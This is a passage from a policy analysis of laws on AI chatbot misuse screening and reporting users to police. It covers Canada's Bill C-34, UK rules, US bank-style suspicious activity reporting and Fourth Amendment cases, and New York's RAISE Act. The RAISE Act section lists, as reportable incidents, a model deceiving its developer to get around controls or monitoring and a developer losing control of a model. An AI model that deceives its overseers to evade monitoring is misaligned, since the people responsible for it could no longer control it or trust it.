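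The bill therefore doesn't remove developers' incentive to screen less, and the statistics it requires may not show which developers do so. Operators must count user complaints about the chatbot, but the bill doesn't expressly require them to count automated flags or accounts banned for violence. The Commission could fill this gap by requiring the plan to include those figures.

### Private conversations in a law built for public posts

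Before the government introduced C-34, experts disagreed about whether an online-safety law should cover chatbots. In February 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, urged ministers to include consumer chatbots immediately. It cited OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account and the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make millions of sexualized images of women and children without consent.

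Geist (2026) made the opposing case in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He was responding to reports that the AI minister might press companies to report more private chats to the police, and to suggestions that the government could do this by reviving the Online Harms Act, an earlier bill that died in Parliament in 2025.

Geist's argument starts from the purpose of the earlier bill, which regulated large platforms because sharing and recommendations can spread a harmful post to a huge audience. A chatbot prompt, however, is usually visible only to the user and the provider. The earlier bill also exempted private messages and stated that platforms did not have to search proactively for most harmful content. The government had relied on both safeguards to argue that the bill respected the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution.

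In 2021 the government floated proactive monitoring and rapid mandatory reports to the police. It added those safeguards after critics warned that platforms would over-report and watch lawful speech. Finding dangerous chatbot users would mean analyzing private exchanges, so Geist thinks the government would have to dismantle the safeguards. He sees little difference between a chatbot prompt and the same words in an email, a text message or a search query. He proposed a separate law focused on transparency, which would require companies to fully disclose their user-safety policies and how they enforce them.

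The government also seemed unsure whether the bill should cover AI chatbots. In March, *Ottawa mulls workaround to pass online harms bill without tackling AI* (Patriquin and Osman, 2026) reported that the government might leave them out and let cabinet regulate them later. By April, some of its advisers, including University of Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw, were pressing for chatbots to be included, according to rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026).

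C-34 meets part of Geist's objection. It gives chatbots their own definition and duties instead of treating them as social networks, and it keeps the rule against compulsory searching. The published reporting criteria are close to what he proposed. However, the exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services but not chatbots, which he had warned against.

His comparison with email is weakest for the chatbot's own words. An email provider doesn't write its customers' messages, but an AI company's product writes one side of every conversation, and regulating that side resembles ordinary product safety. The comparison is much stronger for what the user writes, where the police guidelines bring back a version of the 2021 plan without the deadlines or compulsion.

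Companies might still over-report. Luke Neilson argues in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that unclear duties and severe penalties will push them to retain, monitor and disclose more. He is vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against the bill's AI provisions. The bill sets no penalty for failing to make a referral, so the pressure to disclose would be indirect, but it could still exist because a cautious lawyer may treat the regulator's guidelines as a minimum.

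The voluntary approach probably also makes the bill easier to defend in court. The Department of Justice's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. The search protection restrains the state, so it applies only to a limited extent when a company chooses to read its users' chats. If Parliament ordered the company to read them and pass the results to the police, users would have a stronger argument that the state was searching them.

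### The Digital Safety Commission

The Commission would have three to five full-time members. Cabinet would appoint them for renewable terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause, which would give them some protection from a minister who dislikes a decision. Their independence would be limited, because cabinet would also set the number of users above which a chatbot is regulated and decide which purposes exempt a system, and the minister could demand information and reports from the Commission.

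Much of the law's content would come from the Commission's regulations. Mondaq's *Regulations Rule In The Realm Of Privacy* counts 31 areas in which the Commission could make them, and notes that a companion bill, C-36, would add privacy enforcement to its work. The same body would both advise companies on sending chats to the police and protect the privacy of the people who wrote them. That could produce more balanced guidelines or an internal conflict. C-34 requires the Commission to consult the RCMP and the separate Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines on sending chats to the police, and to explain why if it rejects the Privacy Commissioner's advice.

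The Commission could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and compel documents as a superior court can. Inspectors could demand records and, with a warrant, enter premises or computer systems. Hearings would be public unless the Commission found a reason to close them, such as privacy or trade secrets. Even if no shooting had occurred, an investigator could ask to see the kind of review records that British Columbia is now seeking through litigation.

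The bill also lets employees ask the Commission to keep their identity secret when they write to it about their employer. Staff who disagreed with a decision not to call the police, as some at OpenAI reportedly did, could take their concerns to the Commission.

If the Commission has reasonable grounds to believe that an operator is breaking the law, it can order the operator to comply and have the order enforced as an order of the Federal Court. The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Defying an order is an offence with a fine of up to C$20 million or 5 percent of revenue, whichever is greater. An operator can avoid liability by proving that it exercised due diligence.

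The bill offers much less to users harmed by a company's mistake. Anyone in Canada can send the Commission a submission about how an operator is meeting its duties, but the Commission doesn't have to rule on it. Formal complaints, which end in a decision, can only be about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on social media. If a developer wrongly reported the novelist to the police, the chatbot provisions wouldn't entitle her to be told about the report or to have anyone reconsider it.

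### From passage to a first penalty

After the committee finishes, the bill still needs approval from the full House and the Senate. It would then take effect on dates cabinet chooses. Before the Commission can exist, cabinet must designate a minister, appoint members, name a chair and establish a head office, according to the law firm Torys (2026). The Commission must publish each proposed regulation in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, and let the public comment.

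Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative member of Parliament who said the government itself estimates that it will take 12 to 18 months or more for the regulator to be appointed and start issuing rules. If the bill passes in June 2027 and this takes 18 months, the Commission would be ready in December 2028. A first penalty in 2029 would then be fairly quick, because companies would first have to file their plans, inspectors would have to find a violation, and the company would have a chance to contest it.

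The Commission could start sooner with only a chair, who can exercise all its powers alone until two other members are appointed. Cabinet could also bring the basic chatbot duties into force early, since the bill itself contains them and they mainly need a user threshold, but that would risk binding companies before anyone was ready to supervise them. Laidlaw has warned the committee about the same problem with the under-16 ban, and she recommends delaying the ban until the Commission can assess applications for exemption.

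Experts expect a constitutional challenge to the bill's social media ban for under-16s, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says*, and France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar ban in August. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, faults the Charter Statement for defending the ban without evidence or case law. The chatbot duties are in a separate part of the bill, so a court could strike down the ban and leave them in force.

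### Ofcom and the UK's Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom assigned online safety to Ofcom, its existing regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications. Even so, the first duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025, about 17 months after Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

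The UK Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained which AI services the act covers. They include services on which users can share a chatbot's output with one another or create chatbots for other people to use. The act also covers AI tools that search more than one website or database, and those that can generate pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with its user and does none of these things.

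These rules produce odd results for misuse screening. The novelist's chatbot may count as a search service if it looks up police response times on several websites, but may not be covered at all if it answers the same question from what it learned in training, even though the answer could be equally useful to an attacker. Canada's definition avoids this problem by covering private conversation directly, but it has its own odd test about human-like relationships.

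In February 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, the British government announced that it would apply the Online Safety Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. That would put more chatbots under Ofcom's supervision, but these duties are aimed at material that a service shows or produces. A user can reveal a plan for violence while the chatbot's replies remain lawful, and the act contains no general duty to report that user to the police.

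## Bank-style customer checks and suspicious activity reports

US banks must tell the government when they suspect a customer of crime, a duty that Canada's bill and the UK's Online Safety Act leave out. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, several people have proposed the same duty for AI developers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team and now runs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told the New York Times that AI companies should probably send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to federal investigators, according to SFist (2026). He thinks that the police should judge whether a threat is credible, and that OpenAI has been reluctant to share such cases because they reveal how its product may add to the danger.

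*Regulating tech companies like banks* (Wheeler, 2026) sets out a fuller version. Developers would check the identity of customers who use an API heavily, monitor for listed kinds of misuse such as malware, weapons and fraud, and report suspicious use to a central agency. Examiners would test whether the monitoring worked. The model is the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has expanded several times. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, administers the Act.

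### How a bank reports a customer

When a small restaurant company opens a business account, the bank must identify and verify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who controls it, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026). The bank must also understand how the customer will use the account and build a risk profile. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to spare banks from repeating some of these checks each time an existing customer opens another account.

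A developer could fairly easily run these checks on a company that buys API access. Checking everyone who uses a free chatbot would mean collecting ID from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom want help with ordinary tasks such as writing an email. The law would also have to settle how far down the chain of customers a developer must check when its direct customer is another business, as with the novelist's writing app.

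The bank then monitors the account. The restaurant said it would deposit about $3,000 in cash a week, but now it deposits $9,000 three days in a row. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay below that limit is a crime, so the bank's software raises an alert. A developer's classifiers do a similar job with less information. They can't compare the novelist's use of the chatbot with a stated purpose, because she never gave one.

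If the bank's staff can't explain the deposits, the bank files a suspicious activity report. Banks must usually report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting it, or within 60 days if they have not yet identified a suspect. When a case needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement. The 30-day deadline suits money laundering, which can go on for years, but for a planned shooting the telephone call would provide nearly all the value.

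Suspicious activity reports go to FinCEN. Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury must name a single recipient where practicable, and that recipient must pass reports to the appropriate law enforcement or intelligence agencies. In practice, investigators mostly search the reports themselves, using a FinCEN search tool that 464 federal, state and local agencies can access.

The bank, its current and former staff, and any official who knows about the report may not tell the restaurant owner about it. A similar rule would be awkward for a developer, because it normally tells users when it bans them, and an unusually vague notice might reveal the report. A bank must also refuse to hand over a SAR in civil litigation, although the underlying transaction records remain available. Under the same rule, the Tumbler Ridge families could still obtain the shooter's chats, but they might lose access to any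 records that revealed whether OpenAI had filed a report.

The owner can't sue over the report either. The code protects the bank and its employees from liability to "any person" for making the disclosure and for failing to mention it, whatever their contract with the customer says. The wording doesn't require the bank to have been right. The government can still penalize a bank for failing to file reports.

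Finally, examiners from the banking agencies check whether the whole program works. A program needs internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Wheeler stresses that the big penalties are for bad programs, not for individual launderers whom a bank failed to catch. FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 over a program that did not match the bank's risks. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid $3.4 billion after filing no SARs.

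Examination is probably the most valuable part of the banking model for misuse screening. An examiner could review a random sample of the flags that a developer's reviewers had dismissed and check whether the dismissals were correct. Users' appeals never reveal wrongly dismissed flags, and a lawsuit reveals one only after someone has been hurt.

### What Congress would have to change

An AI developer is not a financial institution under the U.S. Code's *Definitions and application* section, which lists banks, casinos, pawnbrokers, car dealers, travel agencies and telegraph companies, but nothing resembling a chatbot. The Treasury can add businesses by regulation if their activity is similar to, related to or a substitute for a listed business's activity, or if their cash transactions are especially useful to criminal, tax or regulatory investigators. An AI agent that moved its users' money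 might meet the first condition. Answering a question about concert-hall exits meets neither, so Congress would have to write a new definition to cover it.

The definition would also need to address zero-retention contracts. These have no equivalent in banking, because a bank can't offer an account whose transactions it never reviews. Congress would have to restrict those contracts or give the duty to the business customers that hold the logs.

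Being on the list doesn't by itself create a working duty. Pawnbrokers and travel agencies are on it, but they were not among the eleven kinds of institution that FinCEN (2026) counted in April 2026 as covered by its program rules. Congress added antiquities dealers to the statute in January 2021 and gave the Treasury 360 days to propose rules. A government copy of the code from February 2026 still showed the addition as waiting for those rules to become final. FinCEN has delayed its final rule for investment advisers until January 2028. A statute that only added "AI developers" to the list could have no practical effect for years.

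Congress would also have to choose which agency receives the reports. FinCEN has a secure filing system and half a century of established law to work from, but its analysts specialize in finance, and a biologist would need to assess a report about someone asking how to grow a pathogen. Placing AI oversight in a financial agency doesn't solve this by itself. New York's frontier AI office is part of the state's financial regulator, but that placement doesn't bring any of the bank-style reporting duties with it.

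The reporting threshold is even harder to set, because a conversation has no dollar amount. Congress could require reports about listed subjects, as Wheeler suggests, or set the level of suspicion that triggers a report. Banks must report what they know, suspect or have reason to suspect. If Congress applied that wording to violence, it would cover many more users than OpenAI's test does, probably including the novelist. The wording in Canada's planned guidelines would do the same.

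Finally, Congress would have to decide whether to give AI developers the same protection from lawsuits that banks have. Without it, users could sue a developer that had wrongly named them in a good-faith report, but the protection would also shield developers from suits over careless reports. On a related point, De Mello Barreto's *Balancing Safety and Privacy* takes the opposite approach and suggests letting users sue when someone improperly accesses or shares their data. A law could combine the two approaches by protecting only reports that a trained person had reviewed and had reasonable grounds to send.

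### Reporting without searching

Congress has already written a narrower duty that does apply to online services. AI developers report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children under Section 2258A of the federal criminal code. Van Dort (2026) explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a provider must report the material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The center forwards reports to police in the United States and abroad. A first failure to report can cost a provider up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

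The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material. Wheeler regards this as its main weakness, and contrasts its maximum fine of $1 million with TD Bank's $1.3 billion fine. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports material it finds on public Facebook feeds but can't see the same material on WhatsApp, which is encrypted by default. AI companies could similarly make themselves unable to see what users write by running models on users' devices, or eventually by computing on encrypted text.

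A duty to report can produce many reports even without a duty to search. OpenAI made 126,597 in six months. But abuse images are unusually easy to find and judge, for reasons that don't apply to violent conversations. Software can match known files, the material is illegal whatever its owner intended, and no company wants to be seen hosting it.

Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for serious threats. Providers would send it content that their systems had flagged, and an expert body would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the hardest decision away from the company. It would also give outsiders an enormous number of users' conversations to read, including many that a developer's own reviewers would have dismissed.

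De Mello Barreto considers an alternative in which developers would have to keep specified records of high-risk interactions, which the government could obtain only through legal process. Harmless users would be much less likely to get a police visit. The records would help investigators after an attack or once they had a suspect, but record-keeping would not have alerted anyone in Tumbler Ridge in June 2025.

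### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by a company acting on its own. A law that requires companies to examine customers' affairs on the government's behalf falls between the two. Five cases cover most of the relevant law.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto highlights three reasons: the government still needed legal process to get the records banks kept, the rules covered particular categories of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. The decision is only a partial endorsement of the current system, because Congress did not authorize suspicious activity reports until 1992. The law the justices reviewed covered records and large cash transactions, and did not require banks to report on a customer's apparent intentions.

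In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a suspected bootlegger had no protected privacy interest in bank records that investigators had subpoenaed, because he had shared the information with the bank. This principle, called the third-party doctrine, is the main reason the government can order banks to monitor their customers without a warrant. If the doctrine applied equally to chatbots, Congress could apply the bank rules to AI developers almost unchanged.

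The third-party doctrine probably doesn't apply equally to AI conversations. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages. Emails also pass through a third party, but the court treated them more like letters than like deposit slips. The Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location data, even though the phone company held the records.

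De Mello Barreto applies three factors from *Carpenter* to AI: how revealing the information is, how broad it is, and whether people can avoid handing it over. Chatbot conversations are very revealing, since a person may tell a chatbot things that could only be guessed from location data. The scale is also large. The argument for protection is weakest on the third factor because users choose to type each question, though that could change as AI is built into ordinary work software. *Carpenter* was deliberately narrow, and the justices have not ruled on chatbots. Still, it is hard to see why a confession typed to a chatbot should get less protection than the same confession in an email.

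The remaining case, *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), shows why section 2258A has survived. A man convicted of child exploitation offenses argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his accounts as agents of the government. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and that providers were free not to search.

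If Congress requires only reporting, the law is fairly safe in court but gives developers a reason not to look for misuse. Requiring monitoring would fix that, but *Rosenow* relied on the fact that the law did not require companies to search. Defendants could then argue that every compulsory scan was a warrantless government search. The government could reply that users had consented in the terms of service, or that the scan was limited to a few catastrophic dangers. De Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether a privacy policy amounts to real consent, and thinks that blanket monitoring would be constitutionally suspect.

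A law could require monitoring only as a condition of offering certain high-risk capabilities, require unflagged chats to be deleted quickly, and forbid police to use reports for unrelated crimes. De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards of this kind, including independent boards to stop the monitoring from spreading to new subjects. These safeguards would strengthen the government's case but wouldn't guarantee that it would win.

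Human review may also affect whether investigators need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images and reported them, but no Google employee had opened the files. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have been more permissive about exact matches to known files. A classifier's flag on a conversation is much less certain than an exact match, so a law that sent these flags to investigators without human review would be especially open to challenge.

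### When a provider may disclose a conversation

Communications-privacy law is a separate obstacle. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what providers may do with customers' messages. Its most important part here, the Stored Communications Act, generally bars covered providers from voluntarily disclosing their contents to the government. De Mello Barreto lists the main exceptions. A provider may disclose messages with the user's consent, when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights and property, or in response to a warrant or other valid legal process.

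A provider may also disclose in an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's threshold for referrals is close to this wording, which may partly explain why OpenAI emphasizes imminence. The exception clearly applies if a user says he will attack a school tonight. A provider would have more trouble explaining why the report couldn't wait for a warrant if the user describes an attack planned for eight months from now or asks for help with a romance scam.

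Congress dealt with the same problem for child abuse material by adding an exception for reports to the national center. It would need to add another for AI reports. Otherwise, one law could require a developer to send what another forbids it to disclose. This assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which OpenAI failed to show in the Tumbler Ridge cases. If it doesn't, developers can already report far more than emergencies, subject mainly to their own privacy promises and state law.

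### A million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifiers flag 90 percent of the dangerous users and 0.1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the classifiers are probably more accurate than any real ones. They would still flag about a million harmless people along with 900 dangerous ones.

Reviewers then read every flag, keeping 90 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. At ten minutes a flag, the review would occupy more than 80 people for a year, which a large developer could afford. The developer would report 810 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones.

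A developer that fears penalties for missed reports might tell its reviewers to dismiss fewer flags. The last row of the table assumes that they keep 99 percent of the true flags and 10 percent of the false ones.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After automated flags | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
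| After strict review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| After defensive review | 891 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 113 |

The defensive policy finds 81 more dangerous users but also reports roughly 90,000 more people who are harmless, or about 1,100 for each additional dangerous user. Whether that tradeoff is justified depends on the danger and on what happens to the people reported. It might be justified for a plot to release a pathogen, but it surely isn't for people who have said something ugly about an ex-husband.

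Even the strict policy's 10,800 reports would far exceed OpenAI's recent pace of a little over 200 referrals a quarter. The reviewers may also remove fewer false flags than calculated, because the example treats their mistakes as independent of the classifier's. In reality, the novelist's questions look alarming to both for the same reason.

Banks face penalties for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, says that no bank has ever got into trouble for filing too many SARs. Banks conclude that they should file when in doubt, and Butler (2026) accepts that conclusion in *More SARs, not better ones*. She also expects the number of reports to grow as banks use AI agents to work through more cases. If AI developers joined the system, one program would flag suspicious use of their software and another would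 write the report.

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab argues that the comparison with banks fails regardless of the numbers. A bank looks for signs of a possible crime in its own records, he points out, while a chatbot company has to predict violence from fragments of language, which may come from someone writing a crime novel, role-playing or venting. Professionals who assess threats want to know about a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and the company usually knows none of this.

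Diab uses Tumbler Ridge as his example. Police already knew the shooter, had made mental-health calls to her home, and had taken guns from the household but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, while OpenAI had only her chats. Diab concludes that government should develop voluntary standards with the companies and put more effort into mental-health care.

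The same facts give some support to a reporting system. The police had the history and OpenAI had the chats, but neither had both. An agency that could see both might have recognized a danger that neither saw alone. Diab discusses such a triage agency and accepts that it could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. But developers already scan them. The agency would add a new reader for the small fraction they pass on, and would put pressure on them to pass on more.

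### What becomes of four million reports

The banks' record is the best available evidence on whether mass reporting works. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts more than 4.105 million SARs in 2025, up 8 percent from the previous year. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million. The two cover slightly different twelve-month periods, but most of the gap probably comes from follow-up reports on continuing activity, which Butler says the usual count leaves out.

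Investigators use the data. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of all Bank Secrecy Act records in fiscal 2025, and the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to those records. About 39 percent of active investigations in the FBI's complex financial crime program were linked to a suspicious activity report or a cash report. The figure was 15 percent for international terrorism investigations, which are closer to what AI developers fear.

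A link may mean very little, though, because an investigator who already has a suspect may search the database and find an old report that merely confirms an address. A system meant to discover unknown attackers is better measured by how many investigations begin with a report. FinCEN gives this figure for one agency, the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent of its new investigations originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89 percent of those began with a SAR.

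In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses this figure to argue for abolishing the act. He estimates from earlier years that the IRS unit opened about 2,631 investigations. On that estimate, about 308 came from all kinds of filing and about 275 from SARs. His title therefore compares the investigations that came from SARs with all 28.7 million reports, most of which concern large cash transactions. A fairer comparison is 275 investigations from 4.8 million SARs, or about one for every 17,500.

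That is still a poor yield, but it is a minimum, because it covers only one agency with a particular interest in tax, and FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI or local cases begin with a SAR. One report can also help several cases years later. According to the IRS, teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out actionable reports and assign the leads. Anthony replies that most reports seem to help only after police have noticed a crime by other means, when they could get a warrant.

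The government has not collected the evidence that would settle this. In 2022, government auditors found that FinCEN received limited data on how agencies used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). In FinCEN's survey of its database users, 86 percent said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a finding that agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4 percent of the separate reports on large cash transactions over roughly a decade.

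Leaving a suspicious activity report (SAR) unread does limited damage, because it can stay in the database until somebody investigates the same customer for another reason. A report about a planned shooting loses most of its value within weeks. The bank model therefore works better for fraud, malware and slow attempts to acquire a weapon, which leave a pattern that investigators could piece together later from several reports. It suits violence less well, because violence needs quick human triage, which the bank system mostly lacks.

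Banks can also warn one another. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and over 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025 referred to this arrangement. De Mello Barreto notes that a user whom one AI developer bans can move to another, so a similar channel might be useful even without reports to the government. Such a channel could also lock a wrongly banned user out of every major model. Users would need a way to learn of the accusation and contest it, which the secrecy of SARs prevents.

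FinCEN is trying to make the system less mechanical. Its April 2026 proposal would let institutions move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones (FinCEN, 2026). Once a bank had properly set up its program, its regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

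The proposal might make banks slightly less defensive, but it leaves the duty to file SARs as it is. The changes would take effect twelve months after a final rule, and FinCEN was still taking comments in June. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't require agencies to tell banks whether their reports were useful. A legislature writing an AI version could require that feedback from the start. A developer that learned which of its referrals had identified real danger could retrain its classifiers, and the public could judge whether the reports were worth the intrusion.

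### Checks by cloud companies

Other proposals would have companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies verify customers who rent enough power to train a frontier model. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted officials to set the threshold with industry and keep adjusting it so that ordinary customers would not face the checks.

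The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting requirement on another from October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. This removed the basis for the reporting requirement but left the 2021 order in place.

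These schemes targeted people who build powerful models. They would not have caught someone who asked ChatGPT for help with an attack, because that person rents no computing power from a cloud company. They matter to misuse screening mainly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer watching the conversation.

Wheeler thinks this gap is not serious, since the most capable open-weight models are so large that most people need a hosting company to run them. He admits that this holds only for hosts in the United States. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about smaller models too, because extra computing power while a model is answering can let it match larger ones on some tasks. Malicious users may therefore not need a frontier developer's model. They recommend supplementing rules about the models themselves with other layers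 of governance, including governance of cloud deployment.

A host that offers a ready-made chatbot can run classifiers much as OpenAI does. But a company that rents out only processors usually can't see the prompts sent to a customer's model, and many customers pay for that privacy. Investigators could use its KYC records to find out who had rented the machines, but the company would have no suspicious conversations to report.

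## New York's frontier AI office in a financial regulator

New York's frontier AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will apply a frontier safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, rather than banking law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Many summaries of the Act describe its original version, which never took effect. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with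 one much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate publishes the final text.

### Who is covered and what they must publish

The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it can cover a developer headquartered in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The publisher behind the novelist's writing app has no duties under the Act because it only built on someone else's model.

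Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which amounts to a short version of the usage policy. It doesn't have to explain how the company enforces those restrictions. The developer must also give people a way to contact it, but it doesn't have to offer a way to appeal a ban.

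Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a set of written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe in detail how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how outsiders assess those safeguards and how the company responds to incidents. The company must follow the framework and review it every year.

The Act constrains misuse screening most strongly by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that classifiers will check every conversation for help with biological weapons and that staff will review each flag within a day. If the developer quietly stops reviewing the flags, it has broken the Act, even if nobody has been hurt.

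But the company writes its own framework, and one that commits only to "appropriate monitoring" would give the state much less to enforce. A company can also weaken a specific promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years. The original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act has no such provision, although the new office could write a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

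### Registration and the fee

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its fee. The Act gives the office no express power to reject a developer because its safeguards are weak, although the requirement resembles a license.

The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details. The codified section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. None of the listed items concerns screening. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and an ambitious office might use that phrase to ask how many people review flagged conversations. A developer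 would probably reply that the legislature meant only information of the kind listed.

Large developers pay the full cost of administering the Act through the fee, which is divided pro rata, a common arrangement in financial regulation. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* puts the state's implementation budget at $10.4 million. If five developers split that equally, each would pay about $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation.

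### The 72-hour report

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 72 hours. The Act recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
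- outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the report by leaving its investigation unfinished.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. It must still send the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae. The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, unlike OpenAI's similar-sounding test for referrals. A user who describes a plan to attack a school tomorrow poses an imminent risk, but this isn't one of the four kinds of incident, so the Act doesn't require the developer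 to tell anyone about that user.

Successful screening usually produces no report either. Anthropic has said it found and blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A regulator could learn a lot from such cases about who is trying to misuse the models and which safeguards work. But if a company stops the user before any harm results, there is generally no critical safety incident to report. The earlier bill listed unauthorized use of a model among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review, so it might have covered some of these cases.

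Large developers must also regularly send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. DFS wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These summaries could be valuable, but they cover the company's use of its models rather than its customers' use.

The public will see little of this material because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Starting in January 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

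### Who can penalize a developer

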